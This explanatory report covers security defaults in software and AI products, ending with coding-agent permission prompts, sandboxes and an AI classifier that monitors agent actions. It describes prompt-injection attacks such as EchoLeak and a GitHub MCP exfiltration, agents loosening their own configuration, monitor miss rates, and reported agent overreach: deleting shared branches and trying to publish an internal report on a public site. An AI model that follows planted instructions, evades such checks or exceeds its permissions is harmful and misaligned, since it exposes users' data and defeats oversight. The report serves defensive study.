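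A customer who wants a public bucket now has to remove the block and then grant access, so misunderstanding one option no longer exposes the files. Amazon made the change on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It did not change existing buckets, probably because many companies deliberately use public buckets to serve images and other website files.

The losses fell mainly on people who had never dealt with Amazon, and Amazon could fairly say that its customers had chosen the settings. That may be why Amazon took over four years to make an available protection a universal default. It still had some reason to act, because newspapers usually named it as well as the customer and it had competitors in cloud storage.

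### The 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud

When the vendor runs the whole service, customers can't fall behind on updates, but they depend on the vendor to notice and stop attacks. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an investigation by a panel of US officials and outside experts, explains how the hackers got in.

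When a person signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before letting the holder in. The hackers had one of these keys and used it to sign their own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. A second flaw meant that tokens signed with the consumer key also worked for business and government accounts. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any mailbox on the service worldwide.

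The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a more expensive licence that logged when someone opened a message. Cheaper licences did not include that log. Microsoft traced the tokens to the stolen key ten days after the department contacted it, and then blocked them for all customers. When the board finished its review, Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses about the theft but still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

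The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The board recommended that Microsoft consider delaying new features until it had substantially improved security, and that cloud providers include basic logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had already agreed to provide more logs for free, after government pressure in July 2023.

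Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, four months after it disclosed the breach, and expanded it in May 2024, a month after the board's report. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security over other priorities, much as Gates had in 2002, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. *Securing our future* (Microsoft, 2025) puts the work at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, compared with at most 1,400 for the Windows review of 2002, if all 8,500 participants worked on it full time for two months.

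Microsoft did not explain how it counted, and the amount of effort shows little about results. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputed the claim that this was the largest such project in history, because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products as it had in 2002. Microsoft has reported some relevant changes. Its November 2025 report included enforced secure defaults in Azure, its cloud platform, according to Chambers's *Microsoft makes ‘steady progress’ with Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) shows that the programme is still running. All these accounts of progress come from Microsoft, and the Trump administration dismissed the members of the review board, the obvious body to check them, in January 2025.

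### The voluntary pledge

In May 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, asked companies to promise better security publicly. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals for companies to work towards within a year:

- more use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of at least one recurring class
- wider installation of patches
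- a policy that permits outsiders to test products and report flaws
- fuller and prompter CVE records
- better logs for detecting intrusions

The pledge covers business software and leaves out physical devices, so it would not have applied to the cameras in the Mirai botnet. It is not legally binding, and CISA does not enforce it or check that companies follow it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA had wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted.

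Sixty-eight companies signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge on the first day, and 248 had signed after six months. Jack Cable, who helped lead the project, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that about 15 reports by then showed concrete, measurable progress. He said CISA would not remove companies that failed to report, because customers should be able to see who had not followed through.

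The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* collected results from five signatories. Amazon began requiring multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts and said nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled for the first time since April 2024. Microsoft began requiring it for several cloud services and started publishing CVE records for critical flaws it fixes on its own servers. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, turned on automatic updates for its cheaper models and said more customers were installing patches, but gave no figure. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, reported that 91% of its customers' administrators used multi-factor authentication and set a target of 100%. Okta (2025) also began tying administrators' sessions by default to the network address they had signed in from, which makes a stolen session harder to use elsewhere.

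Several of these companies did change their defaults, but it is hard to credit the pledge with the changes. Amazon said it was already well aligned with the goals on the day it signed, and Fortinet had already met many of them. Companies that expected to do well had the most reason to sign. The pledge may have led companies to make some changes sooner, which is roughly what Cable claimed.

Government support then weakened. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and the initiative's other two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported about 300 signatories by then. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a vendor's blog post, gives 367 for 2026, while an undated copy of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267. Few signatories have shown much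 progress publicly, and CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from at least ten companies.

CISA has not formally ended the initiative. One of its officials cited it in July 2026, when the agency published advice on vulnerability reporting (Jamison 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). But CISA has fewer people to promote it. In October 2026 the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to Geller (2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*).

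According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), figures CISA published in August 2026 show that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. This is weak evidence against the pledge, because much of the code predates it and not all of the vendors signed it. But the figures do suggest that the goal of removing recurring causes is still far off. The article adds that CISA did not address why voluntary pledges had achieved less than it hoped.

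On 9 November 2026, Zabierek and Lord announced the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit to continue the work outside government (*Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, 2026). They argue, as Anderson did in 2001, that the industry's incentives reward speed to market and leave customers to deal with the consequences. One of the institute's aims is to measure the state of software security. Two years earlier, Cable had said that CISA wanted an independent organisation to judge what the signatories had achieved.

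## The first AI products and their defaults, 2022 to 2025

From 2022 on, many developers built AI products out of free parts. They downloaded a model from a public website, ran it on someone else's server program, and later connected it to other services through a shared protocol. The makers of these parts wanted them to be easy to try, so they often left out passwords and other checks. Microsoft sold finished assistants to people who would never see a configuration file. Its problems with defaults were different, and it could fix some of its products without involving customers.

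### Model files that could run programs

A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in format called pickle for saving data of this kind. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function Python can reach. Loading a stranger's pickle file can therefore run any code the stranger put in it. Security researchers had warned about this since at least 2011, but it mattered less while people mostly loaded files they had saved themselves. It became a serious problem once anybody could upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site.

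In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only a short header and the numbers. This is a structural fix, because the file contains no instructions to carry out. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, which found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. The auditors also found that missing checks allowed one file to pass as two different formats, and the developers added those checks.

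EleutherAI also advertised that safetensors files loaded about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. The speed probably helped adoption, because security alone did not persuade everyone. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) quotes a developer who told a sceptical colleague that the format was more about speed than precaution.

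Casey and colleagues followed 1,032 older model repositories (project folders on Hugging Face) up to August 2024. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. The tool sends the model's owner a proposed change, and 83.5% of these proposals across the whole site were still unanswered. Developers reported converted files that crashed or behaved differently from the original, which gave some owners reason to hesitate. Of the studied repositories that did convert, 98.7% kept the old files, so programs could still load the old format.

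*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but it covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and it checked many doubtful files individually instead of relying on file names. Pickle's share among all popular models may therefore have fallen by much less than four-fifths. More likely, most new models use the safer format while old ones stay as they were, much as Android became safer through its new code.

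Hugging Face scans the remaining pickle files for suspicious instructions and displays a warning. This helps against known tricks, but Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past leading scanners. The scanners also raise many false alarms. In one test by Qin and colleagues, the scanner Hugging Face uses flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Users who see a warning on a quarter of harmless files will learn to ignore the warnings, as Vista's users did with its prompts.

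### PyTorch's safer loading default

PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, saves them with pickle. In late 2022 its developers added an optional loading mode that accepts plain weights and refuses any function not on a short approved list. They began warning in version 2.4 that this mode would become the default, and it did in version 2.6, released in January 2025. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the switch in *BC-Breaking Change* and mentioned a recent case in which an intern at ByteDance had sabotaged the training of models by planting code in saved model files. In its release announcement, PyTorch called the new default an important security improvement and warned that it would break some existing programs.

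Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch's safe mode would reject. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can approve the blocked functions one by one, but they have to judge which are safe. The maintainers of some libraries built on PyTorch, including the text-analysis library flair, instead switched safe mode off in their own code. Flair's users got the old behaviour back without choosing it, and probably without noticing.

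The safe mode also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier an attacker could run commands on the user's machine even with the safe mode on. People who followed the best available advice were therefore exposed until version 2.6. A second flaw, which could corrupt memory and perhaps let an attacker run code, lasted until version 2.10. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of that Linux system as vulnerable.

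A restricted pickle loader still has to interpret instructions from an untrusted source, which is why it keeps needing patches. Safetensors avoids this, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026) described it as the default format for distributing models on the site. The format's maintainers were by then working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch could use it to save models. PyTorch's developers have also tightened another default. According to the release notes reproduced by NewReleases, PyTorch 2.11 requires confirmation before running code from a repository that the user hasn't marked as trusted. Earlier versions only printed a warning.

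### Ollama's local servers

Ollama is a free program for running a language model on one's own computer. It answers requests from other programs without requiring a password, but by default it accepts connections only from the same computer, a setting MongoDB adopted in 2017. A user can change one setting to reach the model from another device, but this may expose it to the whole internet. Wiz's *Probllama* found that Ollama's package for Docker, a system for running programs in self-contained bundles, listened for outside connections by default and ran with full administrator rights.

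The security company Wiz reported a serious flaw in Ollama on 5 May 2024. The maintainers wrote a fix in about four hours and released it three days later, faster than most Windows or Android vendors have managed. Five weeks after the report, Wiz still found a large number of vulnerable servers on the internet. Users had to install the new version themselves, and because Ollama had no password, an attacker could reach the flaw on any exposed server.

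Several groups have counted exposed servers, with very different results. The largest count comes from SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, a company that scans the internet. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of those servers were in China. Censys had published its own count earlier in *Ollama Drama* (2025), and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) followed with another.

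| Date | Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Wiz | Exposed servers found in a scan | Over 1,000 |
| September 2025 | Censys | Servers visible in one day, on all ports | 21,100, or about 10,600 without suspected decoys |
| January 2026 | SentinelOne and Censys | Different servers seen over 293 days | 175,108, of which about 23,000 appeared persistently |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | Exposed instances | 12,000 |

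Most of the gap between 10,600 and 175,108 comes from differences in method. A scan that runs for 293 days includes machines that were open for only an afternoon, and it can count a home computer again each time its internet provider gives it a new address. SentinelOne saw 36% of the servers in its scan exactly once. Censys removed machines that ran more than 45 services, since these were probably decoys set up to attract attackers. It then sent two harmless questions to the remaining servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. The number of servers open at any moment in late 2025 was therefore probably in the low tens of thousands. These figures don't show whether the number has grown since, because each count used a different method.

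A stranger who finds such a server can use its computing power for free. The danger is greater if the model is connected to tools. More than 48% of the servers SentinelOne observed advertised tool support, but this only means that a program could give the model tools, so the share with dangerous tools attached is presumably smaller.

According to its current documentation, Ollama still requires no authentication for the local server but does require a key for direct access to the models it hosts itself. The company has an obvious reason to know who is using its own machines, but if a stranger uses someone's home computer, the owner bears the consequences.

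### The dispute over Ray

Ray is a free system that spreads AI work across many computers. Users submit programs, called jobs, for it to run. The version that most companies installed had no login for submitting jobs, so anyone who could reach the system over a network could run any program on it. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, researchers at the security company Bishop Fox discovered this in August 2023, and attacks began the following month.

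Anyscale, the company behind Ray, responded in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) to five problems that researchers had reported. It had fixed four, and had changed its own servers to protect customers who used its hosted version. It declined to treat the missing login as a flaw, and TechTarget quotes it calling this "a long-standing design decision". OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) includes Anyscale's reasoning that Ray's documentation restricts its use to a strictly controlled network. The record gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.8 and marks it as disputed by the vendor.

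Anyscale had a reasonable case, since Ray is meant to run other people's code, and a database or a printer on an office network may also rely on the network to keep strangers out. But users evidently connected Ray to the internet, and attackers found it. In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca pointed out that even without a login, Ray could have blocked connections from outside the immediate network by default. Carpenter's argument seems stronger, because that default would have protected people who hadn't read the documentation without interfering with the use Anyscale intended.

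The number of exposed Ray systems is uncertain. PT Security's *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* gives more than 230,000, but no date or scan method. Experience with Ollama is a good reason not to treat such a figure as the number exposed on any one day.

In late 2025 Anyscale added a login to version 2.52, based on a secret token shared by all machines in the system, but left it off by default. Its announcement nevertheless said that the login "makes secure-by-default the new norm". Somebody obtained a second CVE record for this default, but the CVE Program later withdrew it. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), it did so because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and the older record already covered the matter. A vendor can thus keep an open default out of the catalogue by documenting it, which the program's rules of August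 2026 still allow in some cases.

According to the current user guide, later versions of Ray turn the token on by default, starting with version 2.59 for systems on a single machine and version 2.61 for all systems. An older design document, Ray's *Token Authentication*, still gives the default as "disabled", which is correct for anyone who installed version 2.52 and never upgraded. The first version with any login came more than two years after the first known attacks.

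### Connecting models to other services

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for developers to connect a model to outside tools and data. Before MCP, each assistant needed its own connector for each service. With MCP, the developer of a calendar service, for example, writes a small program called an MCP server, and any assistant that supports the protocol can then look up or create appointments.

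The first version of MCP had no authorization scheme, meaning no standard way for a server to check what a given assistant was allowed to do. The specification acknowledged this and let developers devise their own. This was tolerable for the early servers, most of which ran on the user's own computer and communicated only with a program on the same machine, but it was poorly suited to servers on the internet. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers that anyone could reach. Its researchers checked 119 of them by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring authentication.

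The protocol's maintainers added authorization in March 2025 using OAuth, the system behind the web pages where people choose whether to let an app see their calendar. The user approves the access, and the assistant receives a token to present with each request. In June the maintainers fixed a weakness that could have let a malicious server take a token meant for it and try it on another service. Assistants now had to state which server a token was for, and servers had to reject tokens not issued for them.

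Under the November 2025 revision, a server that uses the scheme must check every token in this way and must not pass the assistant's token on to another service. Servers that communicate over the web must also reject requests from web pages they don't recognise, because a malicious page could otherwise reach a server running on the visitor's computer. But authorization is still optional, so a developer can publish a server with no login and comply with the specification, just as Ray's operators could leave the login off.

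The specification also makes assistant developers responsible for getting users' consent. It directs them to get the user's agreement before a tool runs and to treat a server's description of its own tools as untrusted, but states that the protocol can't enforce these principles. Assistants may therefore differ in whether they show the full request and wait for approval or offer an "always allow" button.

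Even a server with perfect authorization can deliver text that contains planted instructions. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with the MCP server for GitHub, where developers store code. An agent that read a public bug report could be led to copy information from the same user's private projects. The agent had a valid token for everything it accessed. Separate tokens for public and private work would have limited the damage, but the specification doesn't set how much a token should cover, and users who want a helpful agent have a reason to grant it broad access.

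### Microsoft Recall

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets users find something they saw, such as a recipe or document, by describing it. Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default on a new line of PCs due on sale four weeks later. Earlier that month, the company's chief executive had told employees to put security before new features.

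Recall's pictures stayed on the computer, which Microsoft presented as a safeguard. But the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tried an early copy and found that Recall kept the text from the pictures in an ordinary database. Disk encryption protected the database if the computer was stolen while switched off, but once the user had signed in, any malicious program they ran could read it. Malware of the kind that normally steals saved passwords could have collected months of messages and bank statements in one file.

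On 7 June 2024 Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on during setup, and that opening it would require a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. A week later it withdrew Recall from the launch. In September it described a redesign that encrypts the screenshots and processes them in a protected area of memory, which even an administrator's programs can't read directly. Users could also remove the feature. Microsoft released Recall to testers in November and to the public in April 2025, eleven months after first announcing it.

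Microsoft reversed Recall's default in 18 days, whereas it had taken about 27 years to block Office macros from the internet by default. The review of its cloud breach had embarrassed the company only weeks before, and its president was due to testify to Congress about the breach. The change was also easier because no company depended on Recall yet, so nobody would complain that a stricter setting had broken something. Microsoft did lose a selling point for the new PCs, and perhaps many future users of Recall, since most people never turn on a feature that is off by default.

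The redesign didn't settle every complaint. Microsoft added a filter to keep card numbers and passwords out of the screenshots, but in December 2024 a reporter for Tom's Hardware found that it missed a card number typed into a plain text window. In May 2025, the developers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, chose not to rely on Microsoft's controls and blocked screenshots of their Windows app by default. Later that year, Microsoft kept to its cautious approach and shipped its first experimental agent features in Windows turned off by default.

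### EchoLeak and repairs on the vendor's servers

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could plant instructions in an ordinary email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot might read the email along with confidential files and send some of the files' contents to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

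Microsoft already used a filter to catch planted instructions and limited where Copilot's answers could send data, but the researchers got past both defenses. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published a CVE record in June with a severity score of 9.3 and said no customers had been affected.

In the exposure formula, d + h / ln 2, a repair on the vendor's servers reduces the users' updating time h to almost nothing, and it also reaches customers who would never have updated. But it does nothing about the vendor's delay d. Microsoft took roughly 120 days over EchoLeak. If customers had then had to install a patch, with half of them doing so every 14 days, the average exposure would have been 120 + 20 = 140 days, so the server-side repair saved only about a seventh, against two-thirds in the first section's example, where the vendor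 needed 10 days. (These are days on which an attack was possible, and there is no public evidence that anyone but the researchers knew of this one.)

Outsiders also find such a repair hard to check. When Google patched Stagefright, researchers could examine the new code and show that one patch was incomplete. Nobody outside Microsoft can compare the old Copilot with the new one. Attackers therefore cannot work out the flaw from the patch, but customers have to trust Microsoft's account of the repair. Aim's researchers can try their attack again, but its failure would not show whether Microsoft had made a structural fix, by changing how Copilot separates strangers' email from confidential files, or only a point fix, by adjusting a filter to detect that particular attack. Only Microsoft has the records that would show whether anyone had used the flaw earlier.

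EchoLeak became public, but Microsoft did not plan to tell customers about another Copilot flaw. In the summer of 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot could sometimes read a file for a user without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed this on its servers in August. It issued no CVE record because it rated the flaw below critical, and its policy was to issue records for its own servers only when a flaw was critical or customers had to act. The fix prevented further gaps but could not restore the missing entries. A company that had used its logs to check whether a departing employee had read confidential files might have drawn the wrong conclusion, and would have learned of the flaw only if it read Korman's account.

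## Coding agents, 2025 to 2026: permission prompts, sandboxes and repeated fixes

Coding agents became common among programmers in 2025. They edit files and run shell commands, usually on the programmer's own computer and with the programmer's full permissions, so a bad command can delete a project or send a password to a stranger. Vendors can make the agent ask before it acts, have a second model check each action, or confine the agent's commands to a sandbox. The main products combine these measures differently.

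### Default settings in four products

The table shows each agent's default settings when a programmer starts it in a project folder. Vendors change these settings often, so each row has a date.

| Product | Date | Runs without asking the user | Sandbox for commands | Network for commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | November 2026 | Reading and editing project files, and other actions that a second model approves | Off | Open, but the second model reviews commands that use it |
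| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | June 2026 | Reading, editing and running commands within the project | On | Off |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | June to August 2026 | Reading | Off | Open |
| Cursor on a Mac | October 2025 | Editing and running commands within the project | On | Off |

Codex relies mainly on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system stops commands from writing outside the project or using the network, and Codex prompts the user for approval before crossing either limit. If the folder has no version control, which keeps old copies of files, Codex recommends read-only access. Its web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which are more likely to expose the agent to planted instructions. OpenAI goes further with its own staff by requiring the sandbox, according to *Running Codex safely*.

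Gemini CLI relies on permission prompts. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes several kinds of sandbox, but the user has to turn one on, and the default profile on a Mac still leaves the network open. Many users have since had to switch products. Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, announced that Gemini CLI would stop working for free users and individual subscribers on 18 June 2026, while companies with licences and customers with paid API keys could keep it. Google offered Antigravity CLI as a replacement, but it is written in a different programming language, so fixes to the old code don't automatically carry over. Studies of OpenBSD suggest that new code may also bring new flaws.

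In late 2025, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor normally updated themselves, while Codex CLI showed users a notice when a new version was available and left them to install it. Automatic updates deliver patches sooner, but they can also change how much an agent does without asking permission.

### How users answered Claude Code's prompts

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 with read-only access by default. It asked permission for almost everything else, except a few harmless commands such as one that prints text. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that constant requests could lead to approval fatigue and so make development less safe.

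Later figures support this. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. As with Vista's prompts, most of the requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they did object when they paid attention. By June 2026, about half of active users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

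Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the organisers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, so programmers protecting their own work may do better. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and their results got worse as they saw more prompts.

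### The optional sandbox

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. Commands inside it can run without a prompt because the operating system enforces the limits, regardless of what the user or the model decides. Anthropic says this reduced prompts by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, a programmer who would have seen 60 prompts would see about 10. If the testers' results apply, seeing fewer prompts would help the programmer catch dangerous commands, but even testers who had seen few prompts missed most of them.

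The sandbox lets commands write only to the project folder and a few other permitted places, and reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that checks each site against an approved list. Both limits are necessary. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any secret it could read, and one that could change any file could alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

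The default configuration is weaker than this suggests. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of June 2026:

- The user has to turn the sandbox on, and it does not run directly on Windows.
- Commands can still read almost the whole disk, including the folders that normally hold login keys and cloud passwords.
- The proxy checks only the name of a site and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't tell an ordinary upload to an approved site from a theft.
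- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs the commands without it, unless an administrator has changed this setting.
- If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it outside. The user then faces a permission prompt again.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* notes that the agent's built-in file tools and any MCP servers still run directly on the computer.

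Anthropic prefers an alternative to sandboxing, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as safe but "high-maintenance". Users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Codex users face the same problem, yet their sandbox has been on by default, so the inconvenience does not rule out a stricter default. But it gives vendors a reason to avoid one while programmers are still choosing between products.

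### Auto mode

In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It began as an opt-in preview for the company's Team customers, as described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Claude Code immediately allows most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo with version control.
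2. It sends most other actions to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no and is set to block when in doubt. If it says block, it considers the action again and reasons through it before making a final decision.
4. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

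A separate filter scans the files and web pages that the agent reads, and adds a warning if something looks like a planted instruction.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the pages it has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier and keeps planted text away from it. If a web page instructs the agent to send a password file to an unknown address and the agent tries to do so, the classifier receives the command, which the user never requested, but not the page. However, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a piece of information, such as the name of a job it proposes to cancel.

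Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch mistakes by an agent that is trying to help. In one internal case, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says auto mode blocked that attempt.

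Auto mode also suspends any rule that would approve nearly every command in advance, because commands approved that way would skip the classifier. Anthropic has been moving this check to its own servers, according to its *Permission modes*. That should let it improve the check without waiting for users to update. If a server doesn't return a verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. By contrast, if the sandbox fails, Claude Code lets the command run by default.

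### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the first version of auto mode:

| Actions tested | Number | Wrong after the quick check alone | Wrong after both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% allowed | 17% allowed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% allowed | 5.7% allowed |

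Adding the second check cuts wrongly blocked actions in auto mode from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also lets through about two and a half times as many real dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

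Anthropic later ran the classifier on the commands it had shown to the paid testers. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers had caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. A person who approves prompts out of habit adds almost nothing as a second check. A careful reviewer might add much more. When Anthropic described the first version of auto mode, it conceded that the mode was arguably a step back for people who read every prompt.

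Anthropic also looked at real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out how often each mode led to a flagged session.

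Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested whether Anthropic could improve the classifier against attacks Anthropic had not seen. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, gave some of them to Anthropic, and kept others secret. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Much of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public. The results are good evidence that the fix covered more than the reported attacks, but they are a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary use because Apollo made its attacks deliberately hard.

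A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only about two in 2,160 (0.09%) succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% when a second model reviewed the agent's requests. Anthropic commissioned the test, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

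### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual subscribers and Team customers who hadn't chosen another setting. By November it was the default on every plan for new sessions in the terminal and VS Code, except in organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules.

The new default lets the agent run commands that it used to ask about. This is probably stricter for the many users who approved everything, since something now checks their commands, but looser for people who read the prompts, although they can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more proposed code changes, though these users may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic ran or paid for all the tests that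 favour the new default.

Neither mode limits what a command can do once it runs. Anthropic states in its security documentation that an approved command "can still write anywhere your user account can". Without the sandbox, the command can also read the user's private files, connect to the internet and start other programs. The classifier, like a person, can misjudge a command, and a test script that looks harmless may do something unexpected. In November 2026, users still had to turn on the sandbox themselves.

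When auto mode and the sandbox are both on, Claude lists the sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. Anthropic says approval opens those sites for that one command only. This avoids asking the user about each new site and limits the harm if the classifier makes a mistake. Codex offers a similar combination, with the sandbox on by default and automatic review as an option.

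### Five flaws and their repairs

Five flaws that researchers reported in the summer of 2025 give some idea of how quickly vendors repaired these products. The security company Tracebit reported the flaw in Gemini CLI, Aim Security the one in Cursor, and Check Point those in Claude Code and Codex. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, reported the one in GitHub Copilot's coding agent.

| Product | Reported | Fixed | Days | What the vendor changed | Kind of fix |
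|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 27 June | 25 July | 28 | Compared commands with the approved list more strictly | Point |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June | 12 August | 44 | Required approval before the agent edits settings that control it | Partly structural |
| Cursor | 7 July | 29 July | 22 | Required approval before the agent changes its list of MCP servers | Point |
| Claude Code | 21 July | 26 August | 36 | Made the warning about untrusted projects clearer | Point |
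| Codex CLI | 7 August | 20 August | 13 | Blocked one way for a project to supply its own configuration | Point |

The fixes took about 29 days on average, less than the 52 days vendors took in 2021 to fix flaws reported by Project Zero and the roughly 120 days Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak. But five well-publicised cases are too few to establish a typical time, and a patch for a program on the user's computer still has to be installed there.

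Four of the five flaws arise because a project folder contains both the material the agent works on and files that configure the agent. Somebody who downloads a stranger's project may therefore also get the stranger's settings, and an agent that can edit the configuration files may be able to loosen its own restrictions. The repair to Claude Code depended on the user reading a warning, which is a weak defence if users approve prompts out of habit.

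Vendors have since made some broader changes. The Codex sandbox makes Codex's configuration folders read-only, even though they are inside the project. Claude Code ignores project settings that would start a session in auto mode or without permission checks. These rules are closer to structural fixes, because they also protect against malicious settings that nobody has reported yet.

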